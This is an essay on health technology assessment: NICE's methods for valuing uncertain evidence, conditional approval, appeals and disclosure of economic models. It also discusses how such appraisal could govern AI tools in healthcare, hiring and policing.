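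The third premise is the most disputed. Every criminal court convicts some innocent people, and few would abolish courts for that reason. Defenders can reply that a fair trial gives each defendant a chance to contest the evidence, and that society does not deliberately convict innocent people to benefit others. On this view, people may accept a risk of error under fair procedures without accepting that anyone's rights can be traded. Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the use. The problem arises for software that helps decide whom the police arrest, but hardly for software that books meeting rooms.

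A hypothetical hospital AI system reorganises a waiting list of 10,000 patients by moving those with a history of missed appointments to the back. As a result, 9,900 patients wait less and gain an average of 0.01 QALYs each, or 99 in total. The other 100 are deaf patients who missed appointments because the hospital used to send reminders only by telephone. They wait longer and lose 0.1 QALYs each, or 10 in total. Leaving costs aside, the net gain is 89 QALYs, and the system would pass unless a QALY to the deaf patients counted at least 9.9 times as much as a QALY to the others.

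One reply is to put a rights check before the appraisal, so that no committee weighs benefits that depend on a clear violation. The hospital would have to correct the missed-appointment records before anyone counted QALYs. This protects the deaf patients well, but such a check is hard to complete in advance. Britain's Equality Act 2010 generally allows no justification for treating someone worse because of their race, but a rule that applies to everyone and disadvantages disabled people can be lawful if it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Interference with the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights can also sometimes be justified. In many cases, the people running the check would therefore need to know how much good the system does, which the appraisal is supposed to find out.

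Proportionality is a more structured way to balance benefits against rights. British courts ask whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a right, whether the measure is rationally connected to that aim, whether a less intrusive measure would be enough, and whether the benefits justify the effect on the people concerned. Shorter waiting times are a legitimate aim, and the system does shorten them. But suppose the hospital could stop counting appointments that patients missed because of inaccessible reminders and still gain 95 of the 99 QALYs. The original system would then fail the third test, whatever its total benefit. HTA could easily adopt that test by comparing a proposed system with its least intrusive workable version as well as with current practice.

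If no such version existed, the last step would again weigh the deaf patients' losses against everyone else's gains. Critics can fairly say that this is still a trade. But a positive total would not be enough, because the hospital would have to justify the burden on those particular patients.

The remaining reply is that HTA already works under equality law. NICE is a public authority, and the summary of equality assessments for the *Health Bill* (2026) says that the 2010 Act requires such bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate unlawful discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. NICE also treats these legal obligations as separate from its consideration of health inequalities, so a committee cannot meet them by citing a favourable DCEA. In the hospital case, a committee would have to consider the deaf patients specifically, and could recommend the system only with accessible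 reminders and corrected records.

This shows that HTA and legal protection can operate together, but the duty of due regard mainly governs how a body decides. Courts can enforce it, and a police force lost the *Bridges* case on facial recognition partly because it had not met the duty. But a committee that had properly considered the deaf patients could still decide that the gains to others mattered more, and the patients would then have to rely on the law's separate bans on discrimination. Private employers are generally subject only to those bans, because the due regard duty applies to public functions.

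A workable order would be to exclude clear violations first, appraise the remaining uses, and then use the evidence from the appraisal to decide whether any interference with a qualified right is proportionate. The people affected would also need notice and a way to challenge decisions about them. In the hospital case, a letter explaining a deaf patient's new position on the list would give them a chance to have the record corrected, and would cost a tiny fraction of what the 99 QALYs are worth.

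## Deciding under uncertainty, in stages

The hypothetical AI tool costs the NHS an extra £2 million a year, but its gain of 100 QALYs a year is only a best estimate. That estimate may rest on a small study, a surrogate outcome or a guess about how staff will respond, and the committee has to decide before anyone knows the true figure.

Assessors measure this uncertainty with probabilistic sensitivity analysis. For each uncertain input in the economic model, such as the number of extra cancers a tool finds, they specify a range of possible values and how likely each one is. A computer randomly draws a value for every input, calculates the costs and QALYs, and repeats this thousands of times. The average net benefit across the runs gives the expected net benefit, and the share of runs with a positive net benefit gives the probability that the technology is good value.

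Suppose the invented tool produces 150 QALYs a year in half of the runs and 50 in the other half. With a threshold of £25,000 per QALY, the net benefit is £1.75 million a year in the good case and minus £0.75 million in the bad one. The average is £0.5 million a year, so a committee that had to make a single, final decision should accept the tool, despite a 50% chance that it will leave the population worse off.

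*The Cost Effectiveness of Ecotherapy as a Healthcare Intervention* describes NICE's approach in similar terms. The expected result should determine whether to fund a treatment, but uncertainty still matters because the decision may turn out to be wrong. In practice, NICE's HealthTech committees may be more cautious about a technology when they are less sure of its value.

### What an answer would be worth

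If the committee knew the truth before choosing, it would accept the tool in the good case and reject it in the bad one. Half the time it would gain £1.75 million and half the time nothing, an average of £875,000 a year. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the difference between that and the best choice available now:

EVPI = £875,000 − £500,000 = £375,000 a year.

Multiplying the chance of a wrong decision by its cost, 0.5 × £750,000, gives the same figure. With a full simulation, analysts take the result of the best option in each run, average those results, and subtract the average for the option that does best overall.

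Analysts who calculate the value per person then scale it up to the whole population. *A lesson in business*, an evaluation of financial incentives for exercise at work, multiplied the value for one person by Northern Ireland's 695,000 employees and counted one year of benefit. The £375,000 figure already covers the whole NHS, so it needs to be scaled only by the number of years. *How to Ease the Pain* treats the scaled-up total as the most a health system should pay for research. Real studies are worth less than this because they reduce uncertainty without removing it.

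If the supplier also charged £500,000 more a year, the tool's expected net benefit would fall to zero and the EVPI would rise to £625,000. This situation may be common because, as Lovell, Barnish and colleagues (2025) point out in *NICE’s early value assessment*, companies have an incentive to charge the most a buyer will pay. The researchers' group at the University of Exeter carries out early assessments for NICE, and they warn that these quick assessments cannot give reliable estimates for borderline products.

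Committees rarely seem to use these calculations. *Will the reformed Cancer Drugs Fund address the most common types* found little evidence of them in NICE's decisions on cancer drugs, although committees may have weighed the same questions in other terms. NICE does not require them after an early assessment. They would often be impossible, because an EVPI calculation needs a model that can simulate uncertainty. Lovell and colleagues count nine early assessments that NICE published or updated in the year to September 2025, of which only four had a newly built or adapted economic model and another two had cost analyses.

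### Adopt now or wait

Suppose the NHS could use the tool for five years, and a free study would establish its true value at the end of the first year. Suppose also that future costs and benefits are not discounted. The NHS then has three options.

- **Adopt without research.** The NHS gains an average of £0.5 million a year, or £2.5 million in total.
- **Adopt with research.** The NHS gains £0.5 million in the first year, then £875,000 in each of the other four, because it drops the tool if the news is bad. The total is £4.0 million.
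- **Wait for the research.** The NHS gains nothing in the first year and £875,000 in each of the other four, a total of £3.5 million.

Adopting with research is better here, but the example assumes that the NHS can stop at no cost. If hospitals must first spend £*S* million on equipment and training, and cannot recover that money, the comparison changes. They pay the full amount if they adopt at once, but if they wait they pay only in the good case, which is half the amount on average. Adopting with research is then worth £(4.0 − *S*) million and waiting is worth £(3.5 − 0.5*S*) million, so waiting is better once *S* exceeds 1.

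| Option, total over five years | No set-up cost | Set-up cost of £1 million | Set-up cost of £2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt without research | £2.5 million | £1.5 million | £0.5 million |
| Adopt with research | £4.0 million | £3.0 million | £2.0 million |
| Wait for the research | £3.5 million | £3.0 million | £2.5 million |

The £1.5 million advantage of adopting with research over adopting without it comes entirely from dropping the tool in the bad case. It disappears if the study never finishes or hospitals ignore the result. Even with no set-up cost, early adoption beats waiting only if there is more than a two-in-three chance that the study will finish and the NHS will act on it. This assumes that the study would certainly go ahead if the NHS waited. The case for conditional approval therefore depends heavily on how often companies deliver the evidence they promise.

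### NICE's early-use route

NICE's early-use assessment, which it called early value assessment until 2025, is a fast route for technologies with limited evidence that could meet a pressing need in the NHS. Lovell and colleagues put the usual time from scoping to publication at about six months. Assessors can review the literature rapidly, without a full critique of every study, and use a simplified economic model. NICE's *Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments* sets out four questions for the committee:

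1. Could the technology plausibly meet the need?
2. Could it plausibly be good value for money?
3. How far can the NHS manage the risks to patients, budgets and services, for example with extra safety checks or a different way of charging?
4. Should the NHS use it while researchers gather more evidence?

On the last question, NICE asks for greater confidence in a technology's value if using it involves large unrecoverable costs. The committee also considers whether studies already under way would settle the matter, and whether a recommendation would affect them. The reasoning is much the same as in the set-up example, but without a fixed figure at which waiting becomes better.

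The committee can make one of three recommendations. It can allow use while further evidence is generated, and the NHS can then pay for the technology from its core budget. It can call for more research, in which case the technology can be used only in studies and only with funding from the company or other sources outside that budget. Or it can advise against use, for example because the technology has a safety problem or performs poorly for a high price.

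A recommendation for conditional use comes with an evidence generation plan, which lists the uncertainties that companies must resolve and suggests ways to do so. NICE concentrates on questions that are essential to its later decision and that a company can answer within three years of publication, or longer only in exceptional circumstances. Each company still has to design the research, recruit hospitals and arrange funding, because the plan isn't a study protocol. Hospitals should use the technology during this period only if the company is generating the evidence the plan calls for.

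NICE contacts companies after six months to check that they have started, can ask for a progress report after a year, and expects annual reports after that. It can withdraw a recommendation at any time, for instance if a company stops collecting evidence, if the study will not answer the essential questions, or if serious safety concerns arise. At the end, NICE evaluates the technology again for routine use.

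### Routine and existing use

Routine-use assessment is for technologies with enough evidence to support widespread adoption, including those that have completed a period of conditional use. The committee normally accepts a technology, asks for more research or rejects it. It can allow conditional use only in exceptional circumstances, when it cannot recommend any of the products for routine use. In 2026 NICE listed 117 pieces of guidance for routine use, 28 for early use and 8 for existing use.

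For products that change quickly, NICE suggests calculating a switching value, the level of performance at which the decision would change. The invented tool's switching value is 80 QALYs a year, because 80 × £25,000 equals its £2 million cost. A committee that accepted the tool could publish this figure, and a hospital could then check whether an update had brought the tool's benefit close to it.

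Existing-use assessment compares products that the NHS already uses widely, such as different makes of wound dressing. The main question is whether one is better than the others or worth a higher price, and NICE may ask patients and staff which features matter to them. If the evidence does not show a difference between the products, the guidance sets out what buyers should consider. NICE treats the whole group as established practice, so the scope may not include a comparator from outside it. NICE recommends against using a product at all only in exceptional cases.

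This would be a poor model for AI that has spread before anyone appraised it. An appraisal body that started reviewing hiring tools late could end up ranking rival screening products without asking whether any of them improved on human shortlisting. It would do better to apply the routine-use questions to products already in use and compare them with the older practice.

### Germany's apps on trial

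Germany has run a stricter version of conditional approval since 2020. Doctors can prescribe health apps, known by the German abbreviation DiGA, once the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices has listed them. A low-risk app can get a provisional listing before its maker has proved any benefit. The maker then has 12 months, or at most 24, to supply the proof. If it doesn't, the institute should remove the app. Makers of riskier apps must prove a benefit before their apps are listed.

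The statutory insurers' national association, GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), reports that of the 74 apps listed by the end of 2025, only 14 had shown a benefit when first listed. The other 60 started with provisional listings.

| Outcome for the 60 provisional apps | Number |
|---|---|
| Became permanent | 34 |
| Removed | 16 |
| Still on trial | 10 |

About two-thirds of the 50 apps with a final result succeeded, although one in five of those kept only part of its original coverage. The app makers' association, Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung, reports in its *DiGA-Report 2025* (2026) that the makers of all permanently listed apps had submitted randomised trials. Apps are usually removed because their makers failed to prove a benefit, which does not prove that the apps don't work. Still, the deadline has led to decisions, including some negative ones.

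The main weakness is financial, because a maker can set its own price for the first year and insurers cannot negotiate a new one until the trial period ends. For 40 apps with settled prices, the average price fell from €552 to €227. The lower price applies retrospectively from the thirteenth month, so insurers have to reclaim the difference. They cannot reclaim first-year payments even when an app fails, and they had spent almost €8 million on such payments for apps that the institute later removed.

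The migraine app sinCephalea shows how a deadline can slip. The institute listed it provisionally in October 2022 and removed it 24 months later for lack of proven benefit. A court ordered its return to the list in urgent proceedings, and insurers kept paying the maker's price of €690. Insolvency proceedings against the maker began in February 2025, but the app was not permanently removed until January 2026, after another court ruling. Insurers may lose more than €10 million on the app. Nine makers in all had declared insolvency by the end of 2025.

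GKV-Spitzenverband wants to abolish provisional listing, and AOK-Bundesverband, which represents one of the largest groups of insurers, repeated the demand in August in *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (2026). Both speak for the insurers, who pay. The device makers' association BVMed calls the insurers' report one-sided and points to requirements that it considers opaque or very demanding. The figures support a narrower reform than abolition. Insurers could pay a low provisional price, or hold part of the money in a protected account until the evidence arrives, so that it would not be lost if the maker became insolvent.

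### How often the evidence arrives

NICE's early-use programme has a much shorter record. By May 2025 it had published 21 early assessments and recommended evidence generation in 19 of them, according to Lovell and colleagues, but no company had finished collecting the evidence. NICE launched the programme only in 2022 and most plans allowed three years, so this isn't a failure in itself. Lovell and colleagues expected the first reassessments in 2026.

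NICE has kept approving technologies in the meantime. Wong and McArthur, in *LEARNING WHILE USING*, count 12 early assessments between June 2025 and June 2026. In 11 of them, the committees recommended at least one product for conditional use. The committees were more selective than this suggests, since they recommended only 41 of the 89 products.

Lovell and colleagues expect trouble for several reasons. NICE has set no quality standards for the evidence, and a company that collects it badly faces no clear penalty apart from a greater risk of rejection later. Most plans depend on data from routine care, but NHS datasets are limited. Public funding for the research has come from a single round, which supported seven projects. Lovell and colleagues carry out these assessments for NICE, so they know the process well but may also have an interest in how NICE changes it.

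They also cite research on medicines that found widespread failure to comply with agreed data requests, and evidence that varied greatly in quality or left the main uncertainty unresolved. In one of these studies, *Pharmaceutical Technologies Conditionally Approved*, Pijeira Perez and Hughes identified 54 conditional recommendations among NICE's technology appraisals since 2000 and compared the evidence companies later submitted with what NICE had asked for.

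The UK's multiple sclerosis risk-sharing scheme is the best-known cautionary example. In 2002 NICE declined to recommend two treatments for the disease, beta interferon and glatiramer acetate. The health department and the manufacturers then agreed that the NHS would pay for them while researchers followed more than 5,000 patients. The companies would cut their prices if the treatments proved less cost-effective than the target of £36,000 per QALY.

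The first results did not appear until 2009. Patients had deteriorated faster than the model predicted, but the scheme's scientific advisers thought it too early to change the prices. In 2010, James Raftery, a health economist, called the scheme "a costly failure" in the BMJ. Later analyses were more favourable to the drugs, and NICE recommended most of them in 2018, 16 years after it first refused them.

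The scheme had no untreated control group. Researchers compared its patients with Canadians whom doctors had followed before the drugs existed, and later switched to a different Canadian group. An evidence plan for an AI tool would have the same weakness if every hospital adopted the tool at once, because no hospital would still be working without it. NICE could avoid this by recommending conditional use only at hospitals that join a staggered roll-out.

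### Whether three years suits AI

Three years is a reasonable time to study whether an exercise app reduces back pain, but a long time to study an AI system whose supplier replaces the model every few months. The study may end with good evidence about a version nobody uses any more.

In the base example, the research is worth less if it takes longer. If the study takes three years instead of one, the NHS can use the answer for only two of the five years, and the value of the research falls from £1.5 million to £750,000. If the supplier replaces the tool with a very different one after two years, a three-year study has no value for decisions about the original tool, while a one-year study would still be worth £375,000.

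A shorter limit for everything would create a different problem, because some outcomes take years to appear. A six-month study cannot show whether earlier detection prevents cancer deaths, or whether an employer's new hires turned out to be good at their jobs.

But some evidence goes out of date faster than the rest. A new model can change a tool's accuracy immediately, whereas the effect of treating a cancer a year earlier stays much the same whichever software found it. Lovell and colleagues list resource use, adverse events and long-term effectiveness among the areas that NICE's plans most often mark as essential. An evidence plan for AI could therefore have two timetables. The company would test each new version on a fixed set of local cases within weeks, while researchers studied the slower effects for up to three years. If a version's accuracy fell far enough to bring the tool near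 its switching value, hospitals would suspend it without waiting for the longer study.

This would work best when the newer versions do the same job as the older ones. If an update gave the tool a new role, the older research on how staff respond would no longer apply, and the committee would have to start again.

Waiting for the technology to settle isn't a good alternative. Lovell and colleagues recall "Buxton's law", the observation that a new technology always seems too young for rigorous evaluation until suddenly it is too late. With AI, the time between too early and too late may be only a few months.

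### Taking a tool out again

Conditional approval is useful only if the NHS can reverse it. In the base example, removal costs matter as much as installation costs, because immediate adoption carries an even chance that the NHS will have to pay to remove the tool. Waiting therefore becomes better once installation and removal together cost more than £1 million. If installation cost £700,000 and removal £500,000, adopting with research would yield £3.05 million on average and waiting £3.15 million.

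Lovell and colleagues say that NICE has no guidance on estimating the cost of setting up new ways of working, and that taking a technology out of use may cost extra. For AI, the largest of these costs may never be invoiced. If a breast-screening service left posts empty because AI saved reading time, as it did in MASAI, the service could switch the software off in an afternoon, but training enough radiologists to read every scan twice again would take years.

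The same could happen elsewhere. An employer that dismissed most of its recruiters after adopting a screening tool would have too few left to shortlist applicants by hand, and those who remained might be out of practice. A committee would then find it hard to insist on withdrawing the tool, even with clear evidence against it, and the supplier would know this when negotiating the next contract.

An appraisal body could reduce the problem by requiring early adopters to keep enough trained staff to return to the old process, run that process regularly on a sample of cases, and sign contracts that end when the approval does. NICE already tells buyers negotiating contracts for conditionally recommended technologies to bear in mind that its advice may change. Keeping spare staff would use up some of the tool's expected savings, so the economic evaluation should exclude those savings until the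 evidence is available.

Some organisations could not afford even to keep the old process usable. Their adoption would in effect be permanent, so the body should judge it by the stricter standard for routine use.

### People who cannot refuse

Conditional use makes the people affected a source of evidence, and some of them cannot refuse. A patient can decline a prescribed app but may not know that AI software is used on their scan. A job applicant can avoid screening software only by giving up the chance of the job, and someone who walks past a police camera has no choice.

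Medical research normally requires informed consent, but NHS bodies do not always treat collecting evidence as research. *Models for Access to Maternal Smoking cessation Support (MAMSS)* describes a Welsh project on support for pregnant women who smoked. One of its four sites obtained NHS ethical approval, while the other three classed the work as service evaluation, which does not need approval. The research ethics committee for Wales accepted this. An employer or a police force could also class its evidence collection as service evaluation, often with no ethics committee to review that decision.

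There is a good argument for studying such systems without individual consent. If an employer is going to use the software anyway, applicants face the same risk whether or not anyone measures the results, and measuring them may lead to the software's removal. Letting people opt out could also bias the results, because those who opt out might differ from those who don't. Ethics committees sometimes waive consent for reasons like these when a study would otherwise be impracticable and adds only minimal risk.

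The argument is much weaker when the approval is the reason the system is in use. The appraisal body would then be exposing people to a possible wrong to learn something that mostly benefits others. A wrongful arrest or the loss of a job would also be hard to describe as a minimal risk. Stopping the system later would protect other people but would not undo either harm.

Conditional use should therefore depend on how a mistake would affect people who cannot refuse. An employer could let unproven software fill extra places on the interview list, but not remove anyone a recruiter had chosen. Applicants would know about the trial and could ask for a human decision, and an independent group could stop the trial. Where a false result could lead directly to an arrest, the better choice from NICE's list is "more research", using volunteers or predictions that nobody acts on.

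## Committees, reasons and appeals

No economic model can settle whether better evidence is worth a risk of wrongful arrest, and many ordinary disputes in health are no easier to calculate. NICE's threshold is a range, so a technology whose cost per QALY falls inside it could be approved or rejected, and that cost often depends on assumptions that experts dispute. A formula would still contain somebody's answers to these questions, but outsiders would find it harder to see whose. NICE therefore leaves the decision to a committee, which has to explain it.

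### Who decides and who is heard

NICE's appraisal committees are standing bodies of clinicians, health administrators, academics, people from the drug industry and lay members, according to the High Court in *Servier Laboratories Ltd v NICE* (2009), a dispute over an osteoporosis drug. For devices and software, NICE typically adds up to ten experts on the topic, who may include software specialists, patients and carers. They answer the committee's questions and leave before it decides in private. The experts cannot also have written the outside assessment, because the committee wants their independent opinion of it.

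NICE has a policy on declaring and managing interests, but the people who know most about a subject often have interests to declare. In 2006 NICE removed John Kanis, a leading researcher on bone disease, from a group writing guidance on osteoporosis because of perceived conflicts, although he had declared his interests at the outset. NICE's chief executive later apologised for letting him join. An appraisal body for AI would face this problem constantly, since many of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that make them. It could question them as experts but keep them off the committee.

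Companies can check the outside assessment for factual errors and send representatives to the committee meeting. NICE then publishes the draft guidance and the committee's papers, with confidential information removed, and stakeholders and the public have 15 working days to comment on the draft. NICE will not stop appraising a product just because its maker asks or fails to answer questions, and the missing information may count against the product.

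### Accountability for reasonableness

The best-known defence of such procedures comes from Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, who studied how American health insurers set limits on care in the 1990s. They started from the fact that reasonable people disagree about how to share out limited care, and that no accepted principle resolves the disagreement. People who lose out may still accept a decision as legitimate if the process is fair. Daniels and Sabin called their standard "accountability for reasonableness" and gave it four conditions:

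- **Publicity.** The body publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
- **Relevance.** Those reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting health needs within limited resources.
- **Appeal.** People can challenge a decision, and the body can revise it in the light of new arguments or evidence.
- **Enforcement.** Somebody makes sure that the body meets the other three conditions.

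Critics object that a body could meet all four conditions and still treat people unjustly. The conditions exclude some bad reasons, such as favouritism, but do not determine how much weight each good reason deserves. The relevance condition also depends on who counts as fair-minded. A committee may treat the belief that software should never help decide whom the police arrest as an extreme opinion, when it is the main point in dispute. Critics also object that people with more money and expertise can dominate a process that is formally open to everyone. In 2005, Gibson, Martin and Singer, who studied priority setting in hospitals, proposed a fifth condition, that organisations should reduce such differences in power.

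The first criticism seems right and is another reason to put a rights check before the appraisal. The criticism about power is the most serious for AI outside health care, where the people affected are poorly organised.

### Appeal and resolution

Companies and other consultees, the organisations NICE formally invites to take part, can appeal against its guidance on medicines. NICE's *Making an appeal* allows three grounds: that NICE acted unfairly, that it exceeded its powers, or that its recommendation is unreasonable in the light of the evidence. The last ground applies only if the guidance is "obviously and unarguably wrong, illogical", or does not make sense. The appeal panel does not rehear the case or accept new evidence, so anyone with new data has to ask for a review of the guidance instead. NICE describes appeals as relatively infrequent.

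Guidance on devices and software has a narrower process called resolution.

| | Appeal: medicines | Resolution: devices and software |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 15 working days | 21 days |
| Unfair procedure | Yes | Only if NICE breached its published process |
| Unlawful guidance, including under equality law | Yes | No separate ground |
| Conclusion the evidence cannot justify | Yes | No |
| Factual error | NICE staff usually deal with it separately | Yes |

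NICE defines a factual error strictly. A misquoted statistic counts, but a committee's preference for one statistic over another because it seemed more reliable is a judgement, which nobody can challenge through resolution. If a committee recommended an AI triage tool based on a study that most statisticians would consider worthless, a patients' group could not use resolution to argue that the decision was unreasonable, and would probably have to go to court.

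Resolution can still have some effect on substance. In one assessment of products already in use, a panel upheld a complaint about process and, according to NICE, recommended that the committee meet again to reconsider value for money and how the assessors had searched for and selected evidence.

The lighter process is easier to defend when hospitals are free to ignore the guidance. An appraisal that could lead to thousands of automated rejections or police stops should carry the fuller right of appeal, including the right to appeal on the ground that the evidence cannot justify the conclusion.

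### The Eisai case

The first court case against NICE was over its refusal to recommend donepezil for people newly diagnosed with mild Alzheimer's disease. Eisai, the drug's licence holder, wanted to test the economic model behind the decision. NICE had supplied a read-only copy, which showed the calculations but did not let anyone rerun them with different inputs.

A patients' group with a read-only copy of the model for the invented AI tool could see that the tool produces 100 QALYs a year. The group would need a working copy to halve the assumed share of alerts that staff act on and see whether the tool was still good value.

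In May 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled that fairness required NICE to release the working version of the model. The judgment in *Eisai Ltd, Regina (on the Application of) v National Institute for Health* found that withholding it limited consultees' ability to make "an intelligent response" on something central to the appraisal. NICE had argued that the model was confidential and that releasing it would cause delay. The judges found no duty of confidentiality and thought an extra two or three months mattered little in an already lengthy process. They did not decide whether donepezil was good value. PharmaTimes' *NICE Aricept court ruling* (2008) reports that NICE had to give the model to every consultee and allow 42 days for comments.

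The osteoporosis case tested the ruling where confidentiality was a real obstacle. Researchers at Sheffield University had built a model using unpublished equations for fracture risk. Kanis owned the equations and had supplied them in confidence. A reader could have worked out the equations even from a read-only copy of the model, so NICE did not show it to the drug's manufacturer, Servier, or to its own committee.

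The High Court held that NICE must normally disclose a working model and its data, and should not normally promise to keep them secret. It can make an exception for sufficiently important material if it has tried hard to get permission to disclose it. Even then, it must keep the promise as narrow as possible and continue taking reasonable steps to get permission. NICE had failed to do so. Kanis had offered to discuss disclosure with NICE's chief executive, but no meeting took place. Kanis later said he would have shared the material with named people who promised to keep it confidential.

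### What this would mean for trade secrets

These cases were about the appraiser's calculations. Eisai did not have to reveal how it made donepezil. By the same reasoning, an AI company would not have to publish its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A direct equivalent of these rulings for AI would give consultees a working copy of the economic model for an AI tool, with the error rates and staffing assumptions it uses.

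That would often not be enough. If a supplier reports that its screening software makes no more mistakes with disabled applicants than with others, a disability charity needs to check this by running the software on its own test applications, not by changing numbers in a spreadsheet. An appraisal body could let consultees submit cases to the exact version under appraisal and see the results, without giving them the weights. As with the fracture equations, though, a rival with unlimited access might learn enough from the results to copy the system. The body could limit the number of tests and admit only named people who had signed confidentiality agreements, much as Kanis suggested.

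Some secrets would belong to a company outside the appraisal. For example, an employer's ranking tool may run on a general-purpose model whose developer has no contract with the appraisal body. The body should therefore require permission for testing before the appraisal starts, while the supplier still has a reason to cooperate. If the developer refuses, the body can treat the unverified claims as missing evidence. NICE already says it may disregard an economic model that a company does not supply in a form NICE can run.

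The right should also extend beyond companies. For devices and software, NICE's manual guarantees an offer of the working model only to companies whose products the assessment names. Outside health care, the people with the most reason to test a model would be those on whom an employer or police force uses the system.

### When ministers set the threshold

Fair procedures within NICE do not protect the rules it applies from outside pressure. In December 2025 the UK agreed to spend about 25% more on new medicines, partly by raising NICE's threshold, in return for at least three years of tariff-free medicine exports to the United States. NICE expects the higher threshold to let it approve three to five more medicines a year, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* (2025).

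Ministers then gave themselves the power to direct NICE on the threshold. They also removed NICE's duty to consult on changes to its methods that follow from such a direction, although 76% of the 203 respondents to their consultation had opposed removing it. DHSC's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) limits the power to guidance on technology appraisals and on treatments for very rare diseases, so the power does not cover HealthTech guidance.

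The regulations came into force on 24 March 2026. UK Parliament's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026 Work package* (2026) records that one scrutiny committee criticised the government's explanation as inadequate, and another found an "unusual or unexpected use" of the power used to make the regulations. Motions against the regulations lapsed when the parliamentary session ended. Just Treatment's *Resist Trump's NHS attack* (2026) describes how two campaign groups have since asked the courts to review the change.

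There is a good democratic argument for giving ministers power over the threshold. It affects how much of the health budget goes to new medicines, and voters can remove ministers but not NICE's committees. NICE accepts that an elected government should decide overall spending. OHE welcomes a formal way to change a threshold that had not changed for 20 years, and thinks the threshold could reasonably reflect wider aims such as economic growth. Ministers still cannot tell NICE which medicines to recommend, and the health minister Baroness Merron said in March that there should be a "high bar" for changing the threshold.

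The argument against the power is that ministers can now change the results of many appraisals without interfering in any one of them. Sally Gainsbury of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that the higher threshold would make health care more expensive without benefiting the population as a whole. The health economist Karl Claxton wanted a full assessment of the threshold's effects. In November 2026 the drug industry's trade association estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). That estimate leaves out any losses to other patients, which could be larger.

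Elected ministers are the right people to set a threshold, but they should have to publish evidence and consult first. The trade deal also may not meet Daniels and Sabin's relevance condition. A patient who loses care might accept that the money does more good for someone else, but would have less reason to accept that it secured lower tariffs on exports.

An AI appraisal body would face similar pressure, since governments want AI investment and AI companies can threaten to take it elsewhere. In policing, the minister who set the acceptable rate of wrongful stops might also have promised to cut crime, so Parliament should have to vote on such a figure.

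### People without a patient charity

Patients often have organisations that can take part in an appraisal. The Alzheimer's Society was a party to the Eisai case when it first reached the High Court. The National Osteoporosis Society supported Servier and complained that it, too, could not check the model's results.

Job applicants are much harder to represent than patients. They usually stop being applicants within months, may not know that software rejected them, and compete with one another for the same posts. Trade unions know about work, but they mainly represent people who already have jobs. Suspects have defence lawyers, but those lawyers deal with individual cases, and few charities raise money for suspects. Residents of an area with police cameras may disagree about the cameras, so a residents' association cannot speak for everyone. Police ethics committees may help, but they advise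 the force and do not represent the people it stops.

An appraisal body could combine several partial substitutes. Equality and civil liberties groups could supply expertise, and a randomly chosen panel of residents could say which harms matter most to them. The body could also pay a permanent advocate, supported by a statistician, to argue for the people affected. The advocate would need consultee status, because otherwise only suppliers and buyers might be able to appeal.

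NICE's deadlines show how rules can disadvantage critics. Anyone who wants to appeal against a recommendation to use a medicine must give notice within five working days, while a company has 15 working days to decide whether to appeal against a rejection. Under similar rules for AI, a small group opposing facial recognition could easily miss the five-day deadline.

The supplier also influences the result before any appeal, because it usually decides which studies to pay for, what they measure and when they stop. In a 2006 *BMJ* review of 494 published cost-effectiveness studies, Bell and colleagues found that those with industry funding had about twice the odds of reporting a cost below $20,000 per QALY. The difference may partly reflect companies choosing to study their more promising products, so it does not prove bias. Even if outside reviewers correct doubtful assumptions, they cannot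 recover an outcome that nobody measured. The advocate should therefore help write the scope and the evidence plan, while a question about wrongly rejected applicants can still be added.

### Challenging one decision

A right to appeal against an appraisal is different from a person's right to contest a decision about them. Suppose recruiters wrongly reject 80 of every 1,000 suitable applicants, and ranking software would cut this to 50. A committee could reasonably recommend the software, and an appeal panel could uphold the recommendation. But each of the 50 applicants still wrongly rejected would have grounds for complaint, even though fewer people were wrongly rejected overall.

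One of those applicants would need to know that the employer used software, what information it relied on and why it ranked her low. She would also need access to someone with the authority to change the result. An appraisal panel could provide none of this, because it examines evidence about groups and has never seen her application. In health care, a clinician normally applies the guidance to the patient, and NICE's guidance leaves clinicians responsible for decisions about individuals. There may be no one in that role when an employer uses hiring software. UK data protection law gives people some rights to contest significant decisions that are fully automated, but an employer may argue that these rights do not apply if a recruiter approved the ranking.

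An appraisal body could refuse to recommend a system unless the employer or police force using it gives individuals a working way to challenge decisions. It could also collect the results of those challenges. If reviewers overturned 30 of the first 100 rejections that applicants contested, the body would have good reason to recheck the error rate in its original appraisal, although people who contest a rejection may have stronger cases than those who do not.

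Individual challenges cannot replace the appraisal either. An applicant can show that the software misread her career break, but she cannot see whether it made the same mistake with hundreds of other women. A person stopped in the street because of a false facial recognition match has already been harmed by the time a challenge succeeds.

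## What gives an appraisal force, and how many could be done

An appraisal achieves little unless somebody has to act on it, however fair the procedure. NICE's decisions on medicines matter because the NHS pays for most of the treatment that people in England receive. NHS bodies must fund any medicine that NICE recommends in a technology appraisal, even if local managers would rather spend the money on nurses. The NHS Constitution also gives patients a right to the drug if their doctor thinks it suitable.

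The duty applies only to favourable decisions. If NICE rejects a medicine, hospitals can still legally buy it and patients can still pay for it privately. But few patients could afford a drug like donanemab, and a hospital with a fixed budget has little reason to buy something that NICE considers poor value. Rejection therefore closes most of the English market to a company even if its medicine is licensed, so companies often cut their prices to avoid it.

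NICE's HealthTech guidance, which covers devices and software, has had less force because hospitals can ignore it. In February 2026 NICE announced a partial remedy, the National HealthTech Access Programme. It extends technology appraisals to a small selection of devices, tests and digital tools, and the NHS will pay for those that NICE recommends in the same way as for medicines (Digital Health, *NICE announces National HealthTech Access Programme*, 2026). The first topics include AI tools that highlight suspicious areas in images of prostate and breast tissue (Clinical Services Journal, *Faster, fairer access to HealthTech under new national programme*). Ministers have also referred AI for reading chest X-rays, subject to further evidence.

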